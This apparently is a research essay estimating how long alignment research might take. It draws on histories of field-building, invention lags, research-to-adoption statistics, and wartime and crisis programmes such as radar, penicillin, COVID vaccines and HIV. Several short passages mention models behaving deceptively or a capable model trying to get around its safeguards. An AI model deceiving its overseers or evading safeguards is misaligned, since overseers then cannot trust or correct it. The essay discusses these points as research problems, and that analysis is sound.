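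Muehlhauser is very unsure whether any of this mattered, since the fields may have stalled simply because their central claims were doubtful. With RNA vaccines, harmful reactions in animals convinced many people in the mid-1990s that the approach was a dead end. Two scientists kept working on the problem for about a decade, and interest returned once they had a solution. Good relations with scientists in neighbouring fields probably help, but in this case a laboratory result changed people's minds.

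Useful work toward a stalled field's goal may also continue under other names. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* reports that universities paid little explicit attention to atomically precise manufacturing, Drexler's goal, while DNA nanotechnology and the microscopy that might make it possible were active fields. A forecaster who searches only for the field's original name could miss this progress.

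Muehlhauser concludes that the obvious ways for funders to grow a field, such as paying for conferences, fellowships, courses and research centres, often work. In the early 1980s the John A. Hartford Foundation decided to concentrate on geriatrics, which already had journals and professional societies but few doctors for an ageing population. By 2012 it had made 560 grants worth $451 million. Some of the grants had disappointing results, but Muehlhauser has little doubt that the field would have grown much more slowly without them.

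Funders of the conservative legal movement in the United States had to change their early strategy. The law firms they first supported were organised by region and depended on local businesses, which abandoned their free-market principles when they could benefit from government favours. A critical report in 1980 persuaded many funders to support national organisations and the long-term development of ideas instead, and these did much better.

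These examples show that money can increase a field's size and influence. Neither Muehlhauser nor Snodin measured how long a field's methods then take to become reliable. Muehlhauser also chose his cases partly from earlier collections of philanthropic successes, which would make the usual ways of growing a field look more dependable than they are.

### How long inventions wait

*How Long Do We Wait for New Inventions?* (2026), by Brian Potter, who writes the newsletter Construction Physics, examines a different interval, the time between an invention becoming possible and someone making it. For each invention on a list that ran to 1970, Potter had the AI model Claude estimate the earliest plausible date for making it and the earliest date at which making it would have been straightforward. (Roughly) Daily reprints much of the article, including its main results for the 166 inventions that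 Claude could date.

The straightforward date was no more than 50 years before the actual one for 90 percent of the inventions, and no more than ten years before it for more than half. Thirty inventions appeared more than a century after their plausible date, but only one of those appeared after 1900. Delays were longest for medical inventions and shortest for electronic ones. A missing technology held up inventions far more often than a missing scientific idea did. The jet engine, for instance, required better compressors and heat-resistant steel.

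Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) treats the results as reassuring evidence that people usually invent useful things soon after they can. Its example is the aeroplane, which needed a light, powerful engine. Such engines existed from about 1880, so powered flight became feasible in the late 1880s, and the Wright brothers flew in 1903. But this measures the delay only from when the last missing part was available. Many 19th-century inventors put great effort into flying machines that did not work (Potter, 2026, *Technology as a Search Problem*). The wait was much longer if measured from their first attempts, and they could not have known when a suitable engine would arrive.

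Potter calls the dates an AI's best guess. Claude had information about when each invention appeared and which design worked. Its estimates may therefore put the date an invention became possible too close to the date it appeared, or understate the difficulty of steps whose answers are now familiar. Potter put the full prompt and results online, so others can check them.

The choice of end point matters here too. Claude's early date for the ballpoint pen refers to John Loud's 1888 version, which worked poorly. László Bíró usually gets credit for making a useful one in 1938. The two-wheeled "dandy horse" could have existed in antiquity, but a practical bicycle needed 19th-century manufacturing.

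Potter now thinks of invention as a search through a huge number of possible designs, in which each useful piece of information rules out many at once. With a million candidates, an inventor needs about 20 tests to find the right one if each test eliminates half of those left, but could need nearly a million if each test eliminates only one. He credits the Wright brothers' success largely to how quickly they gathered information. On this view, the time a field needs depends heavily on how much its researchers learn from each experiment, which calendar years measure poorly.

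### Brooks's rule

Brooks thinks, based on long experience in robotics, that a new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. A well-engineered software product then usually needs another 20 years or more to come into wide use, and hardware needs longer. The two stages add up to at least 30 to 40 years for software, the same range as Geoffrey Miller's estimate for a new field.

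The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Brooks supports the rule with examples he picked himself. One of them, neural networks, does not fit the rule well. Researchers published the first mathematical model of a neuron in 1943 and settled on the standard type by 1960, but neural networks did not overtake other methods of labelling images until 2012. Brooks allows for such cases by saying that some ideas take much longer because of false starts or one very hard step, but this means that no slow case can count against the rule.

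When a reader suggested that generative AI might be shortening these cycles, Brooks replied that people had made the same mistake about every technology in his examples. Potter did find that the wait before an invention appeared shrank over time, but that wait ends when someone makes the first version, and much of the interval Brooks describes comes afterwards. Both could be right, because people may have become quicker to notice what is possible without becoming much quicker at developing it. Molecular biology is consistent with this, since the time from demonstration to medicine was no shorter for CRISPR editing than for recombinant DNA.

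### The fields nobody remembers

All these comparisons suffer from survivorship bias, the error that comes from studying only successes. Potter's list contains only things that someone eventually invented. An invention that became possible in 1930 could appear on it only if someone had made it by 1970, so the list omits any wait that began in 1930 and lasted more than 40 years.

The historian of technology Jason Crawford adds another reason in *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* (Roots of Progress). An invention that nobody will buy tends to disappear and may never reach the history books. For example, Korean printers used movable type before Gutenberg, but their invention did not spread in the same way.

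Snodin and Kinniment included two unfinished fields but had trouble finding others that had made some progress and then failed. Snodin thinks they knew of these two because of their contact with effective altruists, rationalists and futurists. One of the two, atomically precise manufacturing, is also one of Muehlhauser's two stalled fields, so the two studies include only three different failures.

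The Kaplan-Meier method corrects for unfinished fields in the data, but not for fields left out of it. In Snodin and Kinniment's sample, seven of the ten fields became self-sustaining within 26 years. If they had overlooked another ten that failed early, the success rate would be seven in twenty, or 35 percent, but the median time for the successful fields would still be 18 years.

Their preference for big fields could bias the times in the other direction, because ambitious technologies may take unusually long. So 18 years may be too long for an ordinary field that succeeds, and 70 percent is probably too high for fields in general. To measure the failure rate properly, someone would need to trace every entry on a list of new fields made before anyone knew how they would turn out, perhaps from a funder's old grant records.

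## Statistics on the lag from research to use

The lag from research to use is easier to measure for a single piece of research than for a whole field, because papers, patents and drug approvals are dated. Studies put the average lag at anywhere from about three years to nearly 30, and the effects of one year's spending on farming research may last for 50 years. Much of the variation arises because the studies start and stop counting at different points.

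### Three ways to get 17 years

Writers on medical research often say that it takes 17 years on average to reach clinical practice. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers on such lags and found three that reached this number by measuring different things.

Jonathan Grant, one of the reviewers, had earlier studied five advances in the care of newborn babies with two colleagues. They started with recent papers on each advance and traced citations back through four generations of research. This covered 13 years for artificial surfactant, which keeps premature babies' lungs open, 21 years for intravenous feeding, and 17 years for each of the other three. These spans depend on the number of generations traced, and a fifth would have made them longer.

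Wratschko's book on the drug industry gives an average of 12 years and an upper limit of 17 for getting a drug from discovery to sale. Balas and Boren put the time from original research to use in practice at 17 years.

Morris and colleagues suggest that the three estimates may agree because citation indexes and people's memories do not reach back far enough to capture the longest lags. The length of the lag matters when justifying research spending. By one estimate, British research on heart disease returns 9 percent a year in health gains if the lag is 17 years, 13 percent if it is 10 years, and 6 percent if it is 25 years.

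### Why stage averages don't add up

Balas and Boren reached their famous figure of 17 years by adding the average lengths of successive stages, which they took from separate studies. One of those studies gave a range of 6 to 13 years. Morris and colleagues calculate that allowing for this range makes the total 17 to 23 years.

Adding the average lengths of successive stages can give a misleading total, even when each average is precise. Suppose three treatments spend 1, 2 and 9 years in the laboratory, and then 9, 2 and 1 years in trials. They take 10, 4 and 10 years overall, so the median total is ten years, but the median for each stage is two years, and adding those gives only four. Means can be added, but only if they describe the same treatments.

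Stages also overlap. Hanney and colleagues studied screening for abdominal aortic aneurysms, dangerous swellings in the body's main artery. A community study of screening began in 1984 and reported in 1991, but the first large randomised trial started in 1989. Adding the full length of the study to the full length of the trial would count two years twice.

### Where the clock starts and stops

Three American studies in the review measure the lag until a drug reaches the market or wins approval. Cockburn and Henderson counted from the research that made each drug possible and found an average of 28 years, with a range of 11 to 67. Sternitzke counted from when chemists first made the drug and found a lag of 11.5 years. DiMasi and colleagues counted from the first clinical tests and found 7.5 years. The studies covered different drugs, but their starting points probably explain most of the difference.

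Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues measured the time from the first published description of a medical treatment to a highly cited paper about it. They used papers from 1990 to 2004 that had more than 1,000 citations. The median lag was 24 years, and the middle half of the cases took between 14 and 44 years. The lag to actual use may be different, because patients may have received a treatment long before or after the highly cited paper appeared.

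Hanney and colleagues found lags longer than 17 years in all seven of their case studies. They explain that some earlier estimates averaged the lags of every paper cited in a clinical guideline, whereas they timed each treatment from its discovery. If a guideline cited a discovery from 25 years earlier, an animal experiment from 17 years earlier and a trial from 9 years earlier, the average lag would be 17 years, even though the treatment took 25.

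### The journey stage by stage

Health researchers usually divide the path from research to use into basic research, research on people, and practice, with a "translation" step between each stage and the next. Few researchers have timed the first step, from basic research to something doctors can test, and only one study in the 2011 review ended with use in practice. Others stopped at a guideline, but doctors may ignore a guideline for years or may already have been doing what it recommends.

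Hanney's group modeled the path from research to use as several overlapping tracks rather than a single line. They count each stage as ending when the next begins, even if work on the earlier track continues, so the stage lengths add up to the total. The table combines some of their stages. All figures are in years, and some are based on estimated dates.

| Case in Britain | Discovery to first research on people | To first research review | To first policy statement | To widespread use | Total |
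|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amlodipine, a heart drug | 3 | 13 | 7 | 0 | 23 |
| Olanzapine, an antipsychotic | 4 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 20 |
| Aneurysm screening | 0 | 20 | 5 | 1 | 26 |
| Bans based on passive smoking | 14 | 5 | 19 | 1 | 39 |
| Cognitive behavioural therapy for depression | 15 | 12 | 12 | 10 | 49 |
| The same therapy for schizophrenia | 17 | 23 | 0 | 8 | 48 |
| Early treatment services for schizophrenia | 6 | none before the policy | 7 | 5 | 18 |

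No stage is slow in every case. The two drugs came into wide use as soon as there was a policy, while the talking therapies took another eight to ten years, perhaps because a health service must first train therapists. The smoking bans took the longest to become policy, 19 years from the first research review. The cases are not a random sample, because the group chose topics with important British research and, where possible, easily available material.

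### From papers to patents

Patents cite the earlier work they build on, including scientific papers, so researchers can measure the time between a paper and a patent that cites it. Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones linked 4.8 million American patents with 32 million papers. They gave a paper a distance of 1 if a patent cited it directly, 2 if a patent cited a paper that cited it, and so on.

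*The Surprisingly Short Journey from Ivory Tower to Patent Office* (Madhusoodanan, 2017) reports that patents appeared about six years after the papers they cited directly, and that indirect links typically formed within 20 years. Of the papers cited at least once, 80 percent were linked to a later patent through a chain of citations, but patents directly cited only about 10 percent of papers. A long chain is weak evidence of use, because the inventor may never have heard of the original paper. Even direct citations can mislead, since patent examiners add some of them.

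The European Research Council, which funds basic research, commissioned a similar study that found a shorter lag. In *Assessing the Influence of ERC-funded Research on Patented Inventions*, Munari, Righi and colleagues (2022) followed 172,683 papers from 6,671 projects. They report that patent applications came 3.69 years after the papers they cited, though elsewhere they give 3.07 years for what appears to be the same interval. The lag from the start of the project was 5.56 years.

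The study could not have found many long lags, because it covered projects that began between 2007 and 2016 and used a patent database from autumn 2021. Patent offices keep most applications secret for 18 months, so a paper from 2016 had only about four years to collect a visible citation. Patents had cited work from 58 percent of the projects that began in 2008, but only 26 percent of those that began in 2016, probably because the older projects had more time to be cited rather than because they were more useful. Ahmadpoor and Jones could include papers from as far back as 1945, which may be why their average is higher.

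Some of the shortest lags measure how fast scientists pick up each other's work. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* (Adams, Clemmons and Stephan, 2006) found that the most common lag between a paper at one American university and its citation at another was about three years. Between companies, the most common lag was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. The most common lag is usually shorter than the mean because a few very old citations pull the mean up.

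### Productivity on American farms

Economists who study productivity don't trace particular discoveries. They compare what an industry produces from its land, labour and machines with what it and the government spent on research in earlier years. In its simplest form, the useful knowledge *K* in year *t* is a weighted sum of past spending *R*:

*K*(*t*) = *b*₀*R*(*t*) + *b*₁*R*(*t* − 1) + *b*₂*R*(*t* − 2) + …

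The weight *b*₂₀, for example, shows how much spending from 20 years ago contributes today. The economists look for the weights that best explain changes in productivity.

*Research Lags Revisited* (Alston, Pardey and Ruttan, 2008) describes an analysis of farm productivity in American states from 1949 to 2002 and public research spending since 1890. The effect of a year's spending on productivity peaked about 24 years later and lasted at least 35 years, and perhaps 50. Breeders need five to ten years to develop and test a new crop variety. Farmers then adopt it gradually, so the benefits may peak 15 to 25 years after the work began. Farmers may keep growing the variety for another decade or more, and breeders may use it as a parent for later varieties.

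Studies of industries other than farming commonly assume that research has its greatest effect in the year a company pays for it, and that the effect then shrinks by about 15 percent a year. At that rate, 44 percent remains after five years (0.85⁵) and 20 percent after ten. Assuming that the effect peaks in the first year leaves no time to do the research or sell the result. In *R&D lags in economic models*, Wang, Alston and Pardey (2025) compared the main models on long-run American farm data. They rejected the models usually used for industry and preferred one with a 50-year lag.

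Farm data cannot establish how long the lag is in other fields, because breeders have to wait for plants to grow and farmers have to adapt varieties to local soil and weather. Some estimates for industry also measure how quickly a company loses the profit from an invention as rivals overtake it, which can happen while the knowledge is still useful. Even within farming, the lag depends on the type of research. According to UW–Madison's agriculture college, the economist Jean-Paul Chavas found that private research had its strongest effect after 5 to 10 years and public research after 15 to 25.

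The shape of the lag is uncertain too. Research budgets change slowly, so economists can barely distinguish the effect of spending 20 years ago from that of spending 21 years ago, and they have to assume that the effect follows a smooth curve over time. Many early studies had short records and capped the lag below 20 years. Alston and colleagues suspect that this made research look more profitable than it was, because it credited recent spending with the results of older work.

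### The research that nobody used

Productivity studies have a large advantage over most of the other studies, which start from a success and work back, because their spending figures include projects that failed. Suppose scientists publish 100 results in the same year, of which ten come into use after 10 years, ten after 30 years, and 80 never. Tracing the 20 successes back to their origin gives an average lag of 20 years, even though only ten of the 100 results are in use after 20 years and most never will be.

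The European Research Council study did follow papers forward, but patents had cited only 7.45 percent of them by the time it ended. Patents will cite some of the remaining papers later, so those are censored cases, like the unfinished fields in Snodin and Kinniment's sample. Others may have proved useful without ever being cited in a patent.

Another review that Morris and colleagues cite found that clinical trials with positive results took four to five years to reach publication, compared with six to eight years for trials with negative or null results. Counting only the trials published within five years will therefore overstate the proportion with positive results.

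### Are the lags getting shorter?

The evidence on whether the lag has changed is mixed. DiMasi and colleagues put the time from first clinical tests to American approval at 8.2 years in a 1991 study and 7.5 years in a 2003 one. Hanney and colleagues reviewed later work on medicines and found that the time between the first and last phases of clinical trials had changed little. In clean energy, the average gap between a paper and the patents that cite it has grown from about five years in the 1980s to about eight. Later inventors have more old papers to cite, however, so the longer gap doesn't prove that new results spread more slowly.

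Computing is the field most relevant to alignment. In Ahmadpoor and Jones's data, computer science is among the sciences that patents cite most directly, and artificial intelligence is among the technologies whose patents build most directly on scientific papers. Ideas in these areas pass through few intermediate papers before an inventor uses them. This suggests that the lag is short, but does not show that it is shrinking.

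Rodney Brooks offers a reason the lag from research to use may seem to be shrinking. Once an idea works well in the laboratory, there is often a "gold rush phase" in which major new variations on it appear every six months or so. The lag for one of these variations may be only months, whereas neural networks took 69 years to get from the first mathematical neuron to success at labelling images. An alignment technique that modifies something developers already do could spread as fast as the variations, but we can't use their speed to predict how long an agenda that still lacks its central idea will take.

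### From one result to a whole field

Lag statistics are most useful once a result exists. If researchers have a working method for catching deceptive behaviour in a model, a forecaster can roughly estimate how long its adoption could take by using a study with a similar start and end point. Even then, medical lags may overestimate the time. For the two drugs and aneurysm screening, 12 to 20 years passed between the first research on people and the first research review, whereas AI developers can test a method on thousands of copies of a model in a day. They would still need a way to tell whether good test results carry over to real use, and nobody knows how long that would take to develop.

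A field can take much longer to mature than a single result takes to reach use, because it needs many results and some depend on earlier ones. In cryptography, four years passed between the publication of OAEP, a method of adding randomness to RSA messages, and the 1998 standard that included it. But that standard came 22 years after Diffie and Hellman founded the public field, because others first had to invent RSA, define security and find a practical way to prove it. A forecaster who added the four-year lag to the founding date would have expected the standard in 1980, two years before Goldwasser and Micali published their definition of security.

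## What war and crisis did to the pace of research

Most of the lags described so far come from ordinary times, when researchers wait for money, reviewers and regulators. Wars and epidemics remove many of those delays, so they are a good test of Geoffrey Miller's claim that nobody has made a field mature faster. Some crisis efforts took a few years, or even months, to do what usually takes decades. Others had plenty of money and political backing but have missed their goals for 40 years.

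### The American wartime research office

In June 1940 the engineer Vannevar Bush persuaded President Roosevelt to set up a committee of civilian scientists to work on weapons. A year later it became part of the new Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which spent $536 million through more than 2,500 contracts. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) describes how OSRD saved time. Its staff could review a project within a week, and researchers usually started weeks or months before anyone signed a contract. OSRD also redirected trained people instead of waiting to train new ones. By October 1941 its projects had involved 78 percent of the country's leading physicists.

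OSRD's record probably makes urgency look more effective than it is, because its leaders favoured problems they thought they could solve during the war. Bush put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rockets for that reason. James Conant, another OSRD leader, recalled that "the basic knowledge at hand had to be turned to good account".

Radar suited this approach well. Heinrich Hertz had shown in 1888 that objects reflect radio waves, and several countries had working radar by the late 1930s. Most sets used long waves, which need large aerials and give a coarse picture. In early 1940 two British physicists built a cavity magnetron, a device that produces powerful microwaves, and a British mission brought one to America that autumn. A new laboratory at MIT started work on 10 November with about 20 scientists and was testing sets on the roof by January. It grew to nearly 4,000 people and supported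 work on more than 100 radar systems. The magnetron was invented during the war, but most of the rest was engineering based on a principle physicists already understood.

### From fission to the bomb

German scientists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, according to the National Park Service, and physicists soon realised that a chain reaction might be possible. For almost three years the American government spent very little on the idea. In October 1941 Roosevelt told Vannevar Bush to go ahead, and after the attack on Pearl Harbor that December he told him to hurry.

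By May 1942 scientists had five possible ways of making the material for an atomic bomb. They didn't know which would work on a large scale, so they proposed building pilot plants for all five. In December a team in Chicago produced the first controlled chain reaction, in a reactor that would have had to run for 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for one bomb.

Closing that gap was largely industrial work. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project Background Information and Preservation Work* puts the project's spending at $2.2 billion by the end of the war. OSRD's fission contracts had come to $19 million when the Army took them over in May 1943, equal to less than 1 percent of that. The project employed 130,000 people at its peak.

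The Army also paid for research, some of which produced unwelcome surprises. In 1944 scientists at Los Alamos found that plutonium from reactors gives off stray neutrons, which would have set off their planned plutonium bomb too early. They switched to a design that uses explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium, and tested it successfully on 16 July 1945. Physicists made important discoveries under pressure, but they could use existing theory to decide what to measure. Urgency alone was not enough. Germany was also at war and had discovered fission first, but it gave its uranium project far less money and never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction.

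### Penicillin by two routes

Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould was killing bacteria in one of his dishes. Few people followed this up until a laboratory at Oxford purified enough penicillin from the mould to cure infected mice in 1940. British companies could not produce enough to treat people in wartime, so Howard Florey, who led the Oxford group, went to the United States for help in 1941.

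OSRD's Committee on Medical Research backed two ways of making penicillin at once. Drug companies and a government farm laboratory tried to grow the mould in bulk, while chemists tried to work out the structure of the molecule and make it artificially. The committee at first thought the chemists were more likely to succeed.

In 1942 drug companies were growing 40 million units of penicillin a month, enough for about 40 patients. By June 1944 they were growing enough for about 117,500 patients a month, and a year later for nearly 650,000. Chemists trying to synthesize the drug had promised results in months, but nobody succeeded until 1957. Both groups had the same wartime sponsor. The growers could raise the yield a little at a time and measure each gain, while the chemists had nothing to deliver until they had solved the whole problem. The synthesis work may even have slowed the growers,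 because companies hesitated to build plants that a synthetic drug could make obsolete.

Something similar happened with malaria after Japan cut off most of the supply of quinine, the standard treatment. The committee supported tests of more than 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people. Chloroquine, which became the leading malaria drug after the war, came too late to help the troops. They relied on atabrine, a German drug already sold before the war, after researchers established in 1943 that it was safe and effective.

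### What the medical contracts led to

In *The Therapeutic Consequences of the War*, Gross and Sampat (2025) examined whether the money changed the course of medical research as a whole, which individual successes cannot show. They sorted the medical committee's 590 contracts by subject, then compared the number of publications from 1930 to 1970 in subjects with and without a contract.

The lasting effect was largest in subjects that few people had studied before the war. A chart in NBER's *Long-Term Effects of the US Medical Research Effort During World War II* (2025) shows that by the early 1950s, publications in these subjects had grown about 100 percent more since 1930 than publications in subjects without contracts. The difference was still about 60 percent in 1970. In well-studied subjects, it peaked at about 40 percent in 1946 and then shrank. The committee's drug categories also produced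 one or two more new drugs a year during the 1950s than other categories. The programme cost about $21 million at the time.

The committee did not choose its subjects at random, so some might have grown anyway, as antibiotics probably would have. The National Institutes of Health took over the committee's last contracts and then funded medical research on a much larger scale, which may account for some of the later growth. A count of papers measures activity, not dependable results, and the new subjects took several years to appear in medical textbooks.

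### Apollo

President Kennedy proposed landing a person on the Moon in May 1961, and Apollo 11 landed there in July 1969. Live Science's *Obama's Energy Plan Faces Tough Road, History Suggests* puts the program's cost at $7 billion a year in 2008 dollars, compared with $4.4 billion for the Manhattan Project. Engineers started with a complete theory of motion in space and 35 years of experience with liquid-fuelled rockets, and the Soviet Union had put a man in orbit a month before Kennedy's proposal.

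The F-1, the engine for the Moon rocket's first stage, was already in development, but several exploded on the test stand because the burning fuel began to oscillate. The engineers had no theory that could predict which design would be stable, so they set off small bombs inside running engines and changed the plate that sprayed in the fuel until the flames steadied on their own after a blast. This took about 2,000 full-scale tests.

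NASA also saved time by flying all three stages of the rocket together on its first flight, in 1967, instead of testing them one by one. But haste probably contributed to a fire that January, which killed three astronauts during a ground test in a capsule filled with pure oxygen. NASA did not fly another crew until October 1968.

A large budget did much less for energy research. The same article reports that the United States spent almost $3.4 billion a year on it after the 1970s oil shock, with little effect. NASA had one goal and was its own customer, whereas a new energy source has to compete with cheap existing ones.

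### Four ways to cut delay

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020. Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December, 326 days later. Vaccines usually take more than ten years to develop, and about 90 percent of candidates fail. In June 2020, Hanney, Wooding and colleagues asked in *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* whether the 17 years that medical research is often said to take could shrink to 17 months. They named four ways to cut delay, and the vaccine developers used all of them.

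One way to speed up research is to spend more, which mainly shortens queues. A promising treatment normally waits while funders and ethics committees deal with other projects. In 2020, COVID-19 vaccines went to the front of every queue. This disrupted other medical research less than it normally would, because many laboratories working on other things had already closed.

Developers also worked in parallel. By April 2020, 78 vaccine candidates were active, so the world did not depend on any one of them. Sanofi and GSK, two of the most experienced vaccine makers, began working together that month, but their first version was too weak in older people, and Europe did not approve their vaccine until November 2022. Teams also overlapped steps they would normally take in turn. The American company Inovio continued its animal studies after it began injecting volunteers.

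Working at risk means starting a step before the previous one has shown it is worthwhile. Moderna initially skipped one stage of animal testing and began testing its vaccine in people two months after the virus's genetic sequence appeared. It also planned to start production before its trials ended. Governments and charities paid for much of this early work, so companies stood to lose less if a vaccine failed.

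Finally, developers and regulators improved their processes. Scientists reported findings on conference calls instead of waiting to publish them, and regulators discussed trial designs with developers as the work progressed. Sarah Gilbert's team at Oxford got ethical approval for its human trial while it was still testing the vaccine in animals.

None of this removed the need for a large trial, and the length of a trial depends on how quickly its participants fall ill:

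time needed ≈ cases needed ÷ (participants × infection rate).

About 43,000 people took part in Pfizer's trial. The main analysis included 8 cases of COVID-19 among people who had received the vaccine and 162 among those who had received a placebo, which gives an efficacy of 95 percent (1 − 8/162). Collecting these cases took less than four months because the virus was spreading quickly. If participants had caught it at a tenth of the rate, the same trial would have taken about ten times as long.

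### The decades before the vaccine

Hanney and colleagues add a fifth way to save time, which is to develop technologies in advance that researchers can adapt to many diseases. One such technology was based on messenger RNA (mRNA), a gene's working copy. Biologists identified mRNA in 1961. In 1990 researchers injected it into mice, whose muscles then made the protein it encoded. By 2018 researchers also had the methods that COVID-19 vaccines would use to prevent inflammation and carry mRNA into cells.

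Earlier work on coronaviruses mattered just as much. After the outbreaks of SARS in 2002 and MERS in 2012, researchers found that the best target for a vaccine was the spike protein on the surface of these viruses. By 2017 they also knew how to hold it in the right shape. Moderna could therefore settle the design of its vaccine two days after the new virus's genetic sequence came out. The company still had to manufacture the vaccine and prove that it worked.

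The table sets the urgent work in each case so far beside the time since an earlier result.

| Effort | Urgent work | Years | Years from an earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microwave radar | 1940–1943 | 3 | 55, from Hertz's experiments (1888) |
| Atomic bomb | 1941–1945 | 4 | 7, from the discovery of fission (1938) |
| Penicillin | 1941–1944 | 3 | 16, from Fleming's observation (1928) |
| Moon landing | 1961–1969 | 8 | 43, from the first liquid-fuelled rocket (1926) |
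| mRNA vaccine for COVID-19 | 2020 | under 1 | 30, from the mouse experiment (1990) |

Radar's urgent period ends in 1943 because the MIT laboratory had made most of its progress on the core technology by then. The bomb is the only case in which people went from a basic discovery to a working product in under ten years.

### Cancer and missile defence

President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in December 1971. Campaigners had called for a cure by 1976, the 200th anniversary of American independence, and often compared the task to the Moon landing. The National Cancer Institute's budget more than tripled in five years. But the American death rate from cancer, adjusted for age, kept rising until 1991. It has since fallen by about a third, partly because fewer people smoke.

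In 1971 researchers did not know what caused most human cancers, and many suspected viruses. In 1976 a team in San Francisco found that a cancer gene carried by a chicken virus had come from normal chicken cells, which suggested that cancers often start when a cell's own genes go wrong. Imatinib, one of the first drugs based on this idea, was not approved until 2001, although the abnormal chromosome behind the leukaemia it treats had been known since 1960. The money paid for much of this biology, but nobody could have planned when the discoveries would come.

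Missile defence, by contrast, relied on physics that was well understood. In March 1983 President Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". His Strategic Defense Initiative spent about $30 billion over ten years, partly on lasers and particle beams, and deployed no defence. In 1987 an American Physical Society panel concluded that it would take at least another decade of research just to find out whether beam weapons could work.

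Even a very good defence would have fallen short of Reagan's aim. Against 8,000 warheads, a system that stopped 95 percent would let 400 through. An opponent could also add decoys more cheaply than the defender could add interceptors. Since 2004 the United States has had a small system against long-range missiles, and it has hit its target in little more than half of its tests. Defences against shorter-range missiles have done much better. Alignment researchers would face a similar problem if a capable model tried to get around their safeguards, or if a single failure could be disastrous.

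### HIV drugs and the HIV vaccine

In April 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, announced that scientists had found the probable cause of AIDS. She hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Human trials began in 1987, but there is still no approved vaccine. In the most encouraging large trial, held in Thailand and reported in 2009, a vaccine reduced infections by 31 percent. Researchers adapted that vaccine for South Africa and stopped the trial there in 2020, after 129 infections in the vaccine group and 123 in the placebo group.

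Drugs came much sooner. A chemist had made AZT in 1964 as a possible cancer treatment, but it failed. In 1985 researchers found that it stopped HIV from multiplying in the laboratory by blocking an enzyme that biologists had known about since 1970. In a trial the next year, 19 patients taking a placebo and one taking AZT died. The United States approved the drug in March 1987. HIV drugs took unusually little time to develop, partly because the regulator let companies apply for approval before they had finished large trials.

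AZT on its own stopped working as the virus became resistant. An infected person produces roughly ten billion new viruses a day. If one in 100,000 resists any given drug, about 100,000 viruses resistant to that drug appear every day. If resistance to each drug arises independently, only one virus in 10¹⁵ resists three drugs at once, and such a virus would appear about every 270 years. In 1996 doctors began combining three drugs, including a new type that blocked a second enzyme. The American death rate from HIV almost halved the following year.

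The HIV drugs and the HIV vaccine targeted the same virus in the same emergency. Drug developers could target enzymes whose function they understood. Vaccine developers usually try to imitate the immunity of people who have recovered, but almost nobody recovers from HIV. The virus also mutates quickly and hides in the DNA of the cells it infects. Most people recover from COVID-19, so developers of its vaccines knew early on that the immune system could defeat it. Money may explain part of the difference between HIV drugs and vaccines, because companies could expect to earn more from a drug that patients take for life, but it can hardly explain a gap of nearly 40 years.

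### Whether urgency mainly helps engineering

A common reading of this history is that urgency speeds up engineering much more than discovery. Penicillin and HIV are the best evidence for this, because in each case people tried two approaches to the same problem under the same pressure, and the one that relied more on existing knowledge succeeded. Missile defence is an exception, because it was an engineering project that failed despite the urgency. The atomic bomb is a partial exception, because its builders had to make several discoveries and still finished quickly.

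The speed at which researchers could tell whether they were making progress explains these cases better. Penicillin growers measured their yields and rocket engineers saw their engines explode, while HIV vaccine researchers often waited years for the result of one trial. But this is easier to judge afterwards than beforehand. The wartime committee expected the chemists to beat the growers, and many people in 1971 thought that cancer needed only money and organisation. These cases are all famous, so they cannot show how often crisis programmes succeed.

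For alignment, this suggests that a crisis would most speed up work on methods that researchers can already test and improve, such as monitoring a model's reasoning. It would probably speed up agent foundations less, since it is hard to tell how far away a useful theory is.

### Whether anyone has sped up a field

Miller's claim is too strong. Microwave engineering was a small specialty in 1940. Between 1947 and 1953, the staff of the MIT laboratory published what they had learned in 28 volumes that ordinary engineers could follow. Penicillin went on general sale in America in 1945. If we allow five years for a track record, it was in reliable use by about 1950, ten years after the Oxford experiments on mice and 22 years after Fleming's observation. Nobody knows how long either would have taken without the war, but penicillin had made little progress in its first decade. The publication figures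 also suggest that wartime money had its largest lasting effect on new subjects.

However, these fields did not have to wait for a younger generation to criticise their founders, because microwave engineers already had a theory of electromagnetism from the 1860s and doctors could see whether penicillin cured their patients. Most of these cases are consistent with a narrower version of Miller's claim, that nobody has sped up a field whose members still disagree about its basic ideas. Cancer research is the most likely counterexample. Researchers widely accepted a genetic theory of cancer within about ten years of the 1971 act, but it is unclear how much time the act saved, because there is no similar field without the extra money to compare it with.

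## What alignment research has produced and how much work it has taken

Alignment researchers still disagree about basic ideas, so alignment may be one of the fields that nobody knows how to speed up. They have one method that almost every chatbot developer uses, and they have greatly reduced some kinds of misbehaviour in tests. But they can't yet predict when a model will misbehave outside a test, and they have only rough estimates of how much work they have done and how much remains.

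### When alignment began

Eliezer Yudkowsky announced a draft that had taken him eight months to write in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* in April 2001. The finished version, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), came out that June. This nearly book-length work proposes ways to design an AI that benefits people and doesn't harm them, even if it becomes far more intelligent than they are. Because the proposal is a plan of work, 2001 passes the test for first deliberate work. It is a poor date for the founding result, because Yudkowsky was designing goal systems for programmers to build deliberately, whereas today's developers shape a model's behaviour through training.

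Yudkowsky's institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), continued to favor designing AI deliberately. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), one participant grants that the fastest route to general AI is probably "some massive kluge of machine learning", but argues that a safety-critical system needs a very different architecture. In its 2014 agenda, MIRI therefore asked basic mathematical questions, such as how an agent should reason about itself.

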